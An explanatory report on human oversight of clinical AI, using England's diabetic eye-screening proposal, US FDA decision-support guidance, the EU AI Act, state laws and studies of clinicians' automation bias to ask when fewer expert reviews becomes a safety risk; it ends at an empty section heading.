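# Human oversight of autonomous clinical AI: when reducing the need for experts becomes a safety problem

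## What do experts do in a clinical AI system, and which of it can be reduced?

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that analyses patients' data, such as scans, photographs or blood results, to find disease, estimate risk, recommend treatment or, in some products, start it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give a working definition of human oversight in which people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. They judge oversight by whether it reduces the number and severity of harms.

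Doctors and other trained staff do much of this work. Their time is scarce and expensive, and health services buy clinical AI partly to use less of it. But somebody often notices an error during that time. Knowing in some detail what experts do with their hours helps to work out which ones a service can give up. Screening for diabetic eye disease is a useful example because the UK has documented every step and has an open proposal to remove people from one of them.

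### One eye-screening system, from training to daily use

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It often causes no symptoms until it threatens sight, so the UK invites people with diabetes aged 12 and over to have their eyes photographed every one or two years. The UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026) describes how England reads the photographs. A primary grader examines every set. A secondary grader re-examines most of the abnormal sets and a random 10% of the normal ones, and an arbitration grader settles disagreements. Unreadable images and those showing the most advanced disease go straight to a grader who decides on referral.

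In 2024 the committee received a proposal to replace the primary grader with software. Secondary graders would see the images that the software flags or cannot read, plus a random 10% of those it clears, and nobody would look at the other 90% of cleared images.

Experts work on such software long before a clinic uses it. The software learns from photographs that people have already labelled as diseased or healthy, so it can learn any mistake the labellers make consistently. Experts also choose the inputs. In England, staff take two pictures of each eye with the pupil widened. In Scotland, they take one, and widen the pupil only when a small pupil has spoiled the image. Some of this early work is no longer needed. Older programs searched for signs that people had specified by hand, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, while newer ones learn which features matter from the labelled images.

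The next step is validation, which means testing the finished software against expert grading. Testing it on the data set used to train it can greatly overstate its accuracy. A fair test uses images from other clinics, with different cameras and staff.

Experts do several kinds of work in daily use. In prior review, a clinician checks a case before the output takes effect, as when a grader checks a flagged image before the patient's result goes out. Retrospective review is the same check made afterwards. In an escalation, the system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it, as it does with an unreadable image. Checking the random 10% is a sampling audit. In an override, a grader replaces the software's answer for one patient.

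Two other jobs are less frequent. Most of these products receive regular updates, which may change the algorithm, and someone has to approve or reject each new version. Someone also has to be able to suspend the system, which means stopping it for a group of patients, for a site or altogether. Gaube and colleagues describe how this might work in a radiology department, where a governance committee would limit the AI to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead would suspend it for the affected conditions, tell the digital team and report the fault to the vendor. The department also needs a fallback, meaning the staff and procedures to do the work while the system is off.

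Some of these jobs take far more hours than others. England screened just over a million people in 2020/21, each with at least four images and up to three graders. Approving an update or suspending a product takes very little time by comparison. The savings are therefore in reading individual cases, especially normal ones, which is where the 2024 proposal would reduce experts' work.

### Counting the mistakes

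Whether software can take over that reading depends first on how often it misses disease and how often it flags people who don't have it. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. A false negative is a person with the disease whom the test clears. Prevalence is the share of people tested who have the disease.

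In 2017, 12.3% of people aged 12 and over with diabetes in the UK had sight-threatening retinopathy. Suppose 10,000 people with diabetes in this age group come for screening, and the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% (both invented to keep the arithmetic easy).

| | Software flags | Software clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has sight-threatening disease | 1,107 | 123 (false negatives) | 1,230 |
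| Does not have it | 1,754 (false alarms) | 7,016 | 8,770 |
| Total | 2,861 | 7,139 | 10,000 |

Under the proposed pathway, people would read the 2,861 flagged sets and audit about 714 of the cleared ones, for a total of 3,575 at the first reading instead of 10,000. The audit would give a decent estimate of how often the software misses disease, but it would include only about 12 of the 123 missed patients. The other 111 would go home with an invitation to return in a year or two.

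The proposal changes who makes the unchecked judgement, but the present English system already has the same gap. Human graders also miss disease, and up to 90% of the image sets that a primary grader calls normal never go to another grader.

Prevalence also matters. In the table, roughly two in five flagged patients have the disease. If the same software were used in a population where 2% have it, that proportion would fall to about one in twelve, and almost all of the grader's cases would be false alarms.

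Real products vary a good deal. The largest and most applicable study that the UK National Screening Committee's reviewers found covered 202,886 screening visits in North East London. Three of the eight products tested matched human graders' sensitivity for disease that needs referral, across age and ethnic groups. Those three had lower specificity than the graders, so they would send more healthy people on to the next stage. The reviewers found no study that ran the whole proposed pathway, with software first and human graders after it, and compared its final grades with those of the all-human version. They judged the evidence good enough for a trial inside the working service, with software either replacing the primary grader or acting as a filter before the primary grader. According to the committee's *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026), the committee itself did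 not recommend automated grading as of May 2026 and took comments on the new evidence until 3 August.

### Why people want fewer experts in the process

The most obvious reason to reduce expert grading is workload. According to the UK National Screening Committee's review, about 4.5 million UK adults had diabetes in 2024, three times as many as in 2000, and nearly all of them need screening. Cost is another reason. The 2024 proposal suggested that fewer grading sessions would make the programme cheaper, but the reviewers found no UK study of cost-effectiveness published since 2020, so the size of the saving is not yet known.

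Delay matters less in eye screening than in an emergency such as a suspected brain bleed. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) argue for human review but concede that it can slow decisions in emergencies.

Experts also disagree. England employs arbitration graders because two trained people can grade the same photograph differently. If each output needs one person's approval, a patient's result depends partly on who was on duty. The labels used to train the software contain the same disagreement.

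Models have improved enough that AI alone can do better on some complex medical reasoning tasks than people using the same AI. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in the journal BMJ Digital Health & AI, reports this but cautions that such tasks cover only part of what doctors do. If the finding holds in a given clinic, adding a reviewer could make care worse. W. Nicholson Price II, a law scholar at the University of Michigan, argues that oversight of medical AI already relies too much on individual clinicians checking each recommendation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

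### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The usual terms for who acts, and when, come from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a non-binding document drafted by an expert group. A companion document, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (European Commission, 2019), defines them. Human in the loop means human intervention in every decision cycle, which the Commission says "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable". Human on the loop means that people can intervene while the system is being designed and can monitor it in operation. Human in command means that people oversee the system's whole activity, including its social and legal effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it.

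In a hospital, the terms usually have a narrower sense. A human is in the loop if a person must act on each case before the system's output takes effect, and on the loop if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The system operates autonomously when its output affects a patient's care without a clinician approving that case first.

One product can fit several of these descriptions, depending on the patient. Under the English proposal, a human is in the loop when the software flags an image, but the decision is autonomous when the software clears an image that the audit does not pick. This makes it hard to assign a whole product to one mode, as Kandikatla and Radeljić roughly propose, with a human in the loop for medium and high risk and on the loop for low risk. In their example of retinal screening, they recommend that a physician review the software's findings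 to avoid false positives, but this leaves open who looks for false negatives.

Scales of autonomy are meant to be more exact, but they disagree with one another. The one that matters most in practice in the United States is probably the American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, part of the code set doctors use to report and bill their services. A panel revised the appendix in May 2026. Under the appendix, assistive software presents clinically relevant data and leaves the interpretation to the physician. Augmentative software produces a new measure, such as a risk score, without drawing a conclusion. Autonomous software reaches its own interpretation and has three levels. At Level I, it recommends a diagnosis or treatment, which a physician accepts or rejects. At Level II, the physician has a reasonable chance to stop it before it acts. At Level III, it acts and continues unless a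 physician intervenes, and someone reviews its performance over many actions.

A product can be "autonomous" for billing purposes even if a doctor must approve everything it recommends. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), which uses a three-level scale for medical AI agents, would probably call this arrangement cooperative. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* would call it advisory, its third-lowest level. When a clinical system is described as autonomous, it helps to ask what happens to a patient if no clinician does anything.

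### How often experts act, and whether they can

These modes and levels mostly describe how often and when a person takes part. Whether that person can still check, correct and stop the system is a separate question. The two are easy to confuse because a clinician who approves every case appears to be in control.

A clinical AI system can be designed so that experts do less of the work but can still correct it. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* gives the example of software that reads prostate MRI scans. The software rules out disease by itself only on a cautious setting, and sends uncertain scans to manual review. Radiologists therefore read fewer scans. But users can override any decision, and if the image is poor or the output does not fit the scan, they should pass the case to a radiologist and write down why. The people who oversee the software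 must understand both how it works and how the clinic handles prostate scans. This is a design on paper, and a busy department might not follow it.

A doctor can confirm every output of a clinical AI system and still have almost no ability to correct it. Suppose an endoscopy unit requires a doctor to confirm each output, as patients would apparently want. In an international survey that *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites, 92.3% of patients considered an endoscopist's oversight necessary. The vendor then installs an update that makes the software worse on one kind of lesion. The doctor cannot inspect the training data or alter the update, and sees too few such lesions to notice the change. Because the patient list is full, the doctor spends only a moment on each confirmation and, through automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts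 it), approves the errors. *Beyond Automation* makes the general point that a process with a human formally in the loop can remain "substantively machine-led". Gaube and colleagues warn of people who are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to prevent it.

Over a longer period, involving experts less often may also reduce their ability to intervene. A grader who reads only flagged images for five years, for example, may get worse at reading the others, a loss known as deskilling. Whether this happens, and how fast, is an empirical question.

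Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen proposed four conditions for meaningful oversight in a 2026 commentary, summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*. Overseers would need knowledge of the system, enough time to judge its output, the authority to dispute its recommendations, and a practical ability to intervene. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, calls the last condition "intervention effectiveness", which is stricter because the intervention must also work.

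Graders in the eye-screening programme would need to know that some products may perform differently by age or ethnicity. The time they have for each set depends heavily on specificity. In the invented example above, 1,754 of the 3,575 sets that graders read are false alarms. If the programme had planned for half as many false alarms, graders would have only about three-quarters of the intended time for each set. A secondary grader has the authority to overrule the software on one patient, but someone more senior has to decide whether to stop it across a whole clinic, and the grader needs a way to reach that person.

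One person does not have to meet all four conditions. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one report, from systemic oversight, such as a developer monitoring many cases for drift (a change in patients, equipment or practice that makes a model less accurate than when it was tested). They add a compliance layer, in which an officer enforces rules and contracts. They also say an overseer needs willingness, which is not one of the four conditions. A grader may know the system's weaknesses and have the time, authority and means to act, but still approve outputs without proper scrutiny because the service rewards speed.

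Practical ability is probably the easiest of the four to lose without anyone deciding to. Suspending the software in the example would send all 10,000 image sets back to human primary graders. If the programme had saved money by no longer employing them, the clinical lead would still have the authority to switch the software off, but there would be no one to read the photographs.

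## What do laws and clinical guidance require of the human?

No general rule in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires clinical AI to always have a human in the loop. EU law will require that people be able to understand, override and stop the software, but it mostly leaves open how often anyone does so. US federal law treats a clinician's ability to check some kinds of software as a reason not to regulate that software. A few narrower laws require a person to decide each case, for example before an insurer refuses to pay for treatment.

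### The American exemption for software that a clinician can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and the legal definition of a device takes in a good deal of software. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision support software from that definition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the exemption, although this guidance binds neither the agency nor the companies. To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

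1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as heart-monitor leads.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
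4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

Eye-screening software analyses medical photographs, so it fails the first criterion no matter how carefully a doctor checks the result. The form of the data can matter as much as what they measure. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. Software that gives advice directly to patients fails the third criterion.

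The fourth criterion covers what the clinician must be able to do. The FDA recommends that the maker explain what the product is for, which data it needs, and how the developers built and tested it, in enough detail for clinicians to judge whether the test patients resemble their own. The output should also show any missing or unexpected data for each patient.

Two of the agency's examples are almost identical. One product ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies, and it is exempt because the clinician can open the full study reports and see which ones best match the patient. The other ranks depression treatments in much the same way, and its users have the same time and training, but it is a device because the maker does not provide the full reports or identify the closest matches.

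Exempt software therefore always has a human in the loop, at least on paper, because a clinician makes the decision. However, the fourth criterion concerns the software's purpose and does not require the clinician to review anything. The FDA notes that some developers may need to run usability tests, but it does not expect them to prove that busy doctors open the study reports. If doctors don't open them, a recommendation can reach a patient without a regulator or a clinician having examined its basis.

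### What the FDA changed in January 2026

According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics argued that the FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute. One of those critics now chairs the Senate's health committee. The Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024) asked the FDA what evidence on automation bias it had reviewed and whether it had any reports of patient harm.

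The FDA issued new guidance on 6 January 2026 and a corrected version on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size.

The most important change probably concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA still reads the third criterion as covering options, not a specific output or directive, so software that gives only one answer remains a device. But the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product otherwise qualifies. For example, a program may recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. If the program also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the FDA will regulate it.

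This is an enforcement policy, so the agency could withdraw it without changing the law. It also depends on someone deciding that only one option is appropriate, and without a regulatory review, the maker will usually make that decision. A doctor shown only one answer has no alternatives on the screen to compare it with.

Urgent decisions remain outside the exemption, but the reasoning has changed. The earlier guidance put time pressure under the third criterion, according to the National Law Review. The FDA now puts it under the fourth, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can benefit from the new policy. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it is subject to FDA oversight, as are alarms for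 sepsis or stroke. The corrected version removed a leftover reference to time pressure from the third criterion, but the agency still cites both criteria in several of its examples of urgent software.

The FDA uses automation bias to support the same argument. It says the bias can lead a clinician to follow bad advice, or to fail to act because the software gave no prompt. The agency reasons that the bias gets worse in urgent situations, but it cites a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference, which is weak support for a policy about hospitals. The paper also provides little evidence about a doctor who has plenty of time and sees one plausible answer on the screen, a situation that the new policy on single recommendations is likely to make more common.

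### Autonomous devices are legal

Makers can still sell software that falls outside the exemption, but the FDA regulates it as a device. For most clinical AI, the maker has to show before sale that it is safe and effective for its stated use, or substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. A maker can also get certain future changes to a model approved in advance.

A device's stated use may, but need not, include a doctor's confirmation. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR for use without requiring a clinician to interpret the images. The software analyses retinal photographs of adults with diabetes and recommends whether a primary care clinic should refer the patient to an eye specialist.

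American federal law allows an autonomous device to work without a clinician because the FDA has reviewed it. Exempt software has had no such review, so it relies on a clinician's judgement. A hospital that lets exempt software act by itself is using it in a way that the agency has never assessed.

### The five abilities in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024, which covers many industries, treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale, or a safety component of such a device. Most software for diagnosis or treatment falls into this group.

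The Act's rules on human oversight, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, require providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively during use. The provider is usually the company that developed the system. It must enable the overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Under point (a), the people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance. In eye screening, the lead grader would presumably need to know how accuracy varies between cameras and ethnic groups, and to see regular audit results.

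Under point (b), the Act requires the provider to make it possible for people to remain aware of automation bias, but not to reduce the bias. A provider could try to satisfy this with a warning in the manual. The hospital mostly controls the things that may cause people to over-rely on software, such as a full patient list or a manager's targets.

Point (c) requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly. For instance, a grader who sees "no referable disease" needs to know whether the software found the retina healthy or just found no disease serious enough to need a specialist.

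Points (d) and (e) require that overseers be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Overseers must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

None of these is a duty to approve every case. The same article does impose such a duty on users of systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. They may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for police, migration and border authorities. EU legislators wrote no similar rule for medical devices, and instead required oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

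It is unclear how far that proportionality extends. If an EU country adopted the English screening proposal, graders could in principle override the software's unaudited all-clears but would have no chance to, because they would never see the images. The provider could argue that a random audit and a way to stop the software are enough. That seems reasonable for a disease that usually progresses slowly, but it would be much harder to defend for suspected brain bleeds.

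### What the hospital has to do

Hospitals and clinics that use high-risk AI are "deployers" under the Act, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page lists their duties. They must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and ensure any input data they control suit the system's purpose. If a hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. It must report serious incidents immediately.

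These duties overlap with van de Sande and colleagues' four conditions for meaningful oversight, but Article 26 does not require one of them, time, unless a court reads it into "necessary support". The Act also lets deployers organise their own resources, so a hospital could appoint a well-trained overseer and then give that person far too many results to check. Neither article expressly requires a fallback. A hospital must suspend a dangerous system, but the Act does not require it to keep enough staff to do the work afterwards.

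### When the European duties start, and whether they will last

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start date to 2 August 2028, a year later than the original Act had set. Legislators delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a model on the market before that date, the high-risk rules will not apply to that model until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. In principle, a private clinic could still be using an old product in 2035 without any duty under Article 14 or 26, though this will probably be rare because AI products change so often.

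The Act's duty on staff training, which it calls AI literacy, already applies, but the Omnibus weakened it. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI literate. Now they must take measures to support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit some of the Act's duties where sector-specific law gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so it could reduce the design duties in Article 14 but not the hospital's duties in Article 26. The EU's current Medical Device Regulation has rules on usability and user error but no article on human oversight, so the Commission may struggle to find an equivalent for Article 14.

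A revision of the device rules could bring a larger change. The AI Act lists product laws in two sections of an annex. Medical devices are in Section A, where the high-risk duties apply directly. Only a few provisions of the Act apply to products in Section B, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them.

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed simpler rules for medical devices. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* records that the proposal would also change that annex. Under the plan, the device rules would become the primary framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The European Parliament voted on 26 March 2026 to move devices to Section B, according to Medical Device Network. In the Omnibus negotiations, however, the Council, which represents the member states' governments,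 wanted to keep both sets of rules. The trade association MedTech Europe reports that the Council's position prevailed, and now sees the revision of the device rules as the main way to address its concerns.

As of early December 2026, that revision is still a proposal. According to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report*, governments supported its aims in June but needed more work to reach a common position. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee's amendments keep most of the Commission's text. On 25 November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote in December.

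In the Omnibus, legislators moved machinery to Section B and told the Commission to write equivalents of the Act's design requirements, including human oversight, into the machinery rules. They did not include Article 26 in that instruction. If they treat medical devices the same way, companies might still have to design for oversight, but hospitals would no longer have an explicit EU duty to appoint competent overseers.

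European data protection law comes closer to requiring a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions that involve health data require safeguards for the person and either their explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Telling someone that they do not need to see a specialist could well count as significant. If so, a health service that wanted software to do this alone would have to meet those conditions.

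### WHO, the international principles and the UK

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses stronger language than most of these laws, but its guidance is not binding. *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) states that humans should remain in control of health systems and medical decisions. It also recommends a "human warranty", in which patients and clinicians help to evaluate the technology, and professionals, patients and designers discuss where the critical points for supervision are. Focusing on critical points leaves room for steps that nobody supervises case by case.

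In 2024 WHO published separate guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in several kinds of data, such as text and images, and generate new content. WHO warns that clinicians may overlook errors they would otherwise have caught, or hand difficult choices to the model. It recommends mandatory post-release audits by independent third parties for models in large-scale use. Such an audit tests the system over many cases, and a hospital could have one whether or not a doctor approves each output.

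Regulators have also agreed on principles for developers. The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2021. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, issued its own version in January 2025.

The seventh principle in the 2021 version applies to models with a human in the loop. Developers should consider whether people can interpret the model's outputs, and should focus on how well the people and the model perform together. Vendors of such models should therefore not rely on the software's accuracy alone. The principle does not specify whether a model should have a human in the loop.

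The UK has no equivalent of Article 14 for medical devices. The MHRA regulates clinical AI under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which contain no general rule that a clinician must approve each output. In September 2025 the agency launched a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on a new framework, with recommendations due in 2026. In December 2025 it issued a public call for evidence on topics including how to divide responsibility between companies, health services and clinicians.

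The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers on the eye screening programme. Until it recommends automated grading, a company that can legally sell its grading software may still be unable to get it used in the programme.

### State laws that reserve a decision for a clinician

The clearest requirements for a human decision are in American state law, and several concern insurance. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers' AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that decision after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. A Texas law passed in 2025 also bars insurers' reviewers from using automated systems to make adverse decisions.

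California's rule protects patients against wrongful refusals, so it requires a human decision when treatment is refused but not when software approves it. The English screening proposal would do roughly the opposite by letting software alone decide that most people need no further care. A patient whose disease the software missed might reasonably want the protection that Californians have against an insurer's refusal.

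Other state laws regulate care itself. A second Texas law from 2025 lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates to the state medical board's standard and tell patients about the AI. Since 2025, Illinois has barred AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy and required a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan or therapeutic recommendation it generates.

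California requires clinics that use generative AI to write messages to patients about their health to include a notice that AI produced the message and instructions for reaching a person, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it. Utah, by contrast, waives some state rules for companies that test AI under supervision.

These state laws come closest to matching the common belief about humans in the loop, but each covers a particular kind of decision. They also specify who must review a decision more fully than how well it must be reviewed. A doctor who spends a few seconds on a refusal may be breaking California's law, but the law sets no minimum time, and the signature on the form would look the same as one given after a careful review.

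| Instrument | Binding? | Who must be able to do what | Does a person have to approve every case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision support software | The statute is; the FDA's guidance is not | A clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation | A clinician makes each decision but need not check the software's reasoning |
| US device rules | Yes | Users do whatever the authorised use specifies | No, unless the authorised use requires it |
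| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Overseers can understand, monitor, interpret, override and stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Yes, from the same date | Hospitals appoint competent overseers with authority and support, monitor the system and suspend it if it presents a risk | No |
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Yes | Patients can object to significant decisions made solely by software | Sometimes, depending on the decision and the exceptions |
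| WHO guidance | No | People stay in control of medical decisions and supervise at critical points | Not explicitly |
| International machine learning principles | No | Developers assess how people and the model perform together | No |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Yes | No specific oversight role for a clinician | No |
| California insurance law | Yes | A licensed clinician decides whether care is medically necessary | Yes, to deny, delay or modify care on those grounds |
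| Texas law on AI in diagnosis | Yes | The practitioner reviews the records that AI creates | Yes, in the form of a review of those records |
| Illinois law on AI in therapy | Yes | A licensed professional reviews and approves what AI proposes | Yes, for treatment plans and therapeutic recommendations |

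## Do clinicians catch the errors they are asked to review?

Much of the law and guidance on clinical AI relies on clinicians recognising wrong output when they see it. Researchers have tested this by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice. In the studies where detected errors can be counted, clinicians caught roughly a fifth to a half of them. Whether their review makes patients safer also depends on how often they reject correct output, which fewer researchers have measured.

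### Wrong advice from a language model

One of the clearest tests took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The course covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received error-free advice. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

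Doctors offered error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, and 18 points for the top diagnosis alone. Both groups were offered sound advice on three of the cases, so the gap on the cases with flawed advice was probably about twice as large as these averages. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so some doctors may never have read the errors.

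The trial had no group working without AI, so it measures the difference between good and bad advice but cannot show whether bad advice is worse than none.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians from 21 countries to each answer 16 exam-style questions about skin disease. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer, with passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

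When the AI was wrong, doctors who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 decisions if none of the citations seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the doctors rated the citations themselves, so the study does not prove that the citations caused the difference. But the result is worrying, because developers add citations partly so that doctors can check the answer.

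In Spain, 13 family doctors held 260 simulated consultations by voice, some with a diagnostic assistant on screen and some without. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro report that doctors, who could list up to three diagnoses, included the right one in 74.6% of cases with the assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant's top suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time.

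The researchers also ran the assistant in the background of the consultations without AI. In those consultations, doctors arrived at its wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time without having seen it. The difference between the two figures could be due to chance, and one author works for the assistant's maker. Still, some of what looks like deference to software may just reflect cases that are hard for both doctors and software, since a reviewer is unlikely to catch an error they would have made.

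### Mammograms, missed cancers and explanations

Earlier experiments with medical images had found a similar weakness. In *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), Sánchez describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for suspicion of cancer, aided by suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

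Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped, but even very experienced readers misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with radiology residents, also found a strong protective effect of training level.

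A missing alert can mislead people too. Sánchez cites an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. To catch missed disease, an eye-screening programme could have a person check every image set the software clears. But if the study's finding holds more widely, reviewers who know the software's verdict might find fewer of the patients it missed than they would without it.

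Many people hoped that explanations of the software's advice would help clinicians catch its errors. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 clinicians and written cases. According to *From model failure to system harm*, advice from a systematically biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly protect them.

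Language models' fluent explanations do not seem to have solved the problem. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that after doctors saw a biased answer from the model, their own answers often stayed the same or got worse. Showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect, though the estimate is very imprecise. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors of their own.

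People may be no better at resisting bad advice from a colleague. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount. This is a reason to doubt that automation bias is peculiar to software, or that a second human opinion is necessarily safe if the second person has already seen the first.

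### What happened in Kenyan clinics

No patient was at risk in these experiments, and errors were far more common than they would be in a product a hospital might buy. Evidence from real care is scarcer. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical documentation, citing Ambrose Agweyu and colleagues' *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (*Nature Health*, 2026).

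Clinicians therefore kept 48 of the 115 harmful recommendations (42%) out of the record. The other 67 entered it, even though the reviewers were practising clinicians with real patients. We can't tell from this how many patients came to harm, because a harmful recommendation in the notes does not always lead to an injury.

Penda Health uses a tool called AI Consult in its primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. It reads the notes as the clinician types and raises an alert if something looks wrong. The software reviews the clinician's work, and the clinician decides whether to accept the correction. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial in 16 clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers, mid-level practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without it. Treatment failed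 within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, a difference that was not significant after adjustment.

An expert panel then examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts. It rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers did not follow the advice in 232 cases. At most 82 of these were alerts that the panel had not rated as safe and appropriate, so the officers disregarded at least 150 that it had, or 16% of the 918. The panel judged 716 of the officers' 1,000 decisions to be unjustified, probably including many in which they followed good advice only in part.

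In this trial, clinicians rejected good advice much more often than they could have accepted bad advice. One mistake may be much more serious than the other, but an assessment of human review needs to include both.

### Why reviewers miss errors

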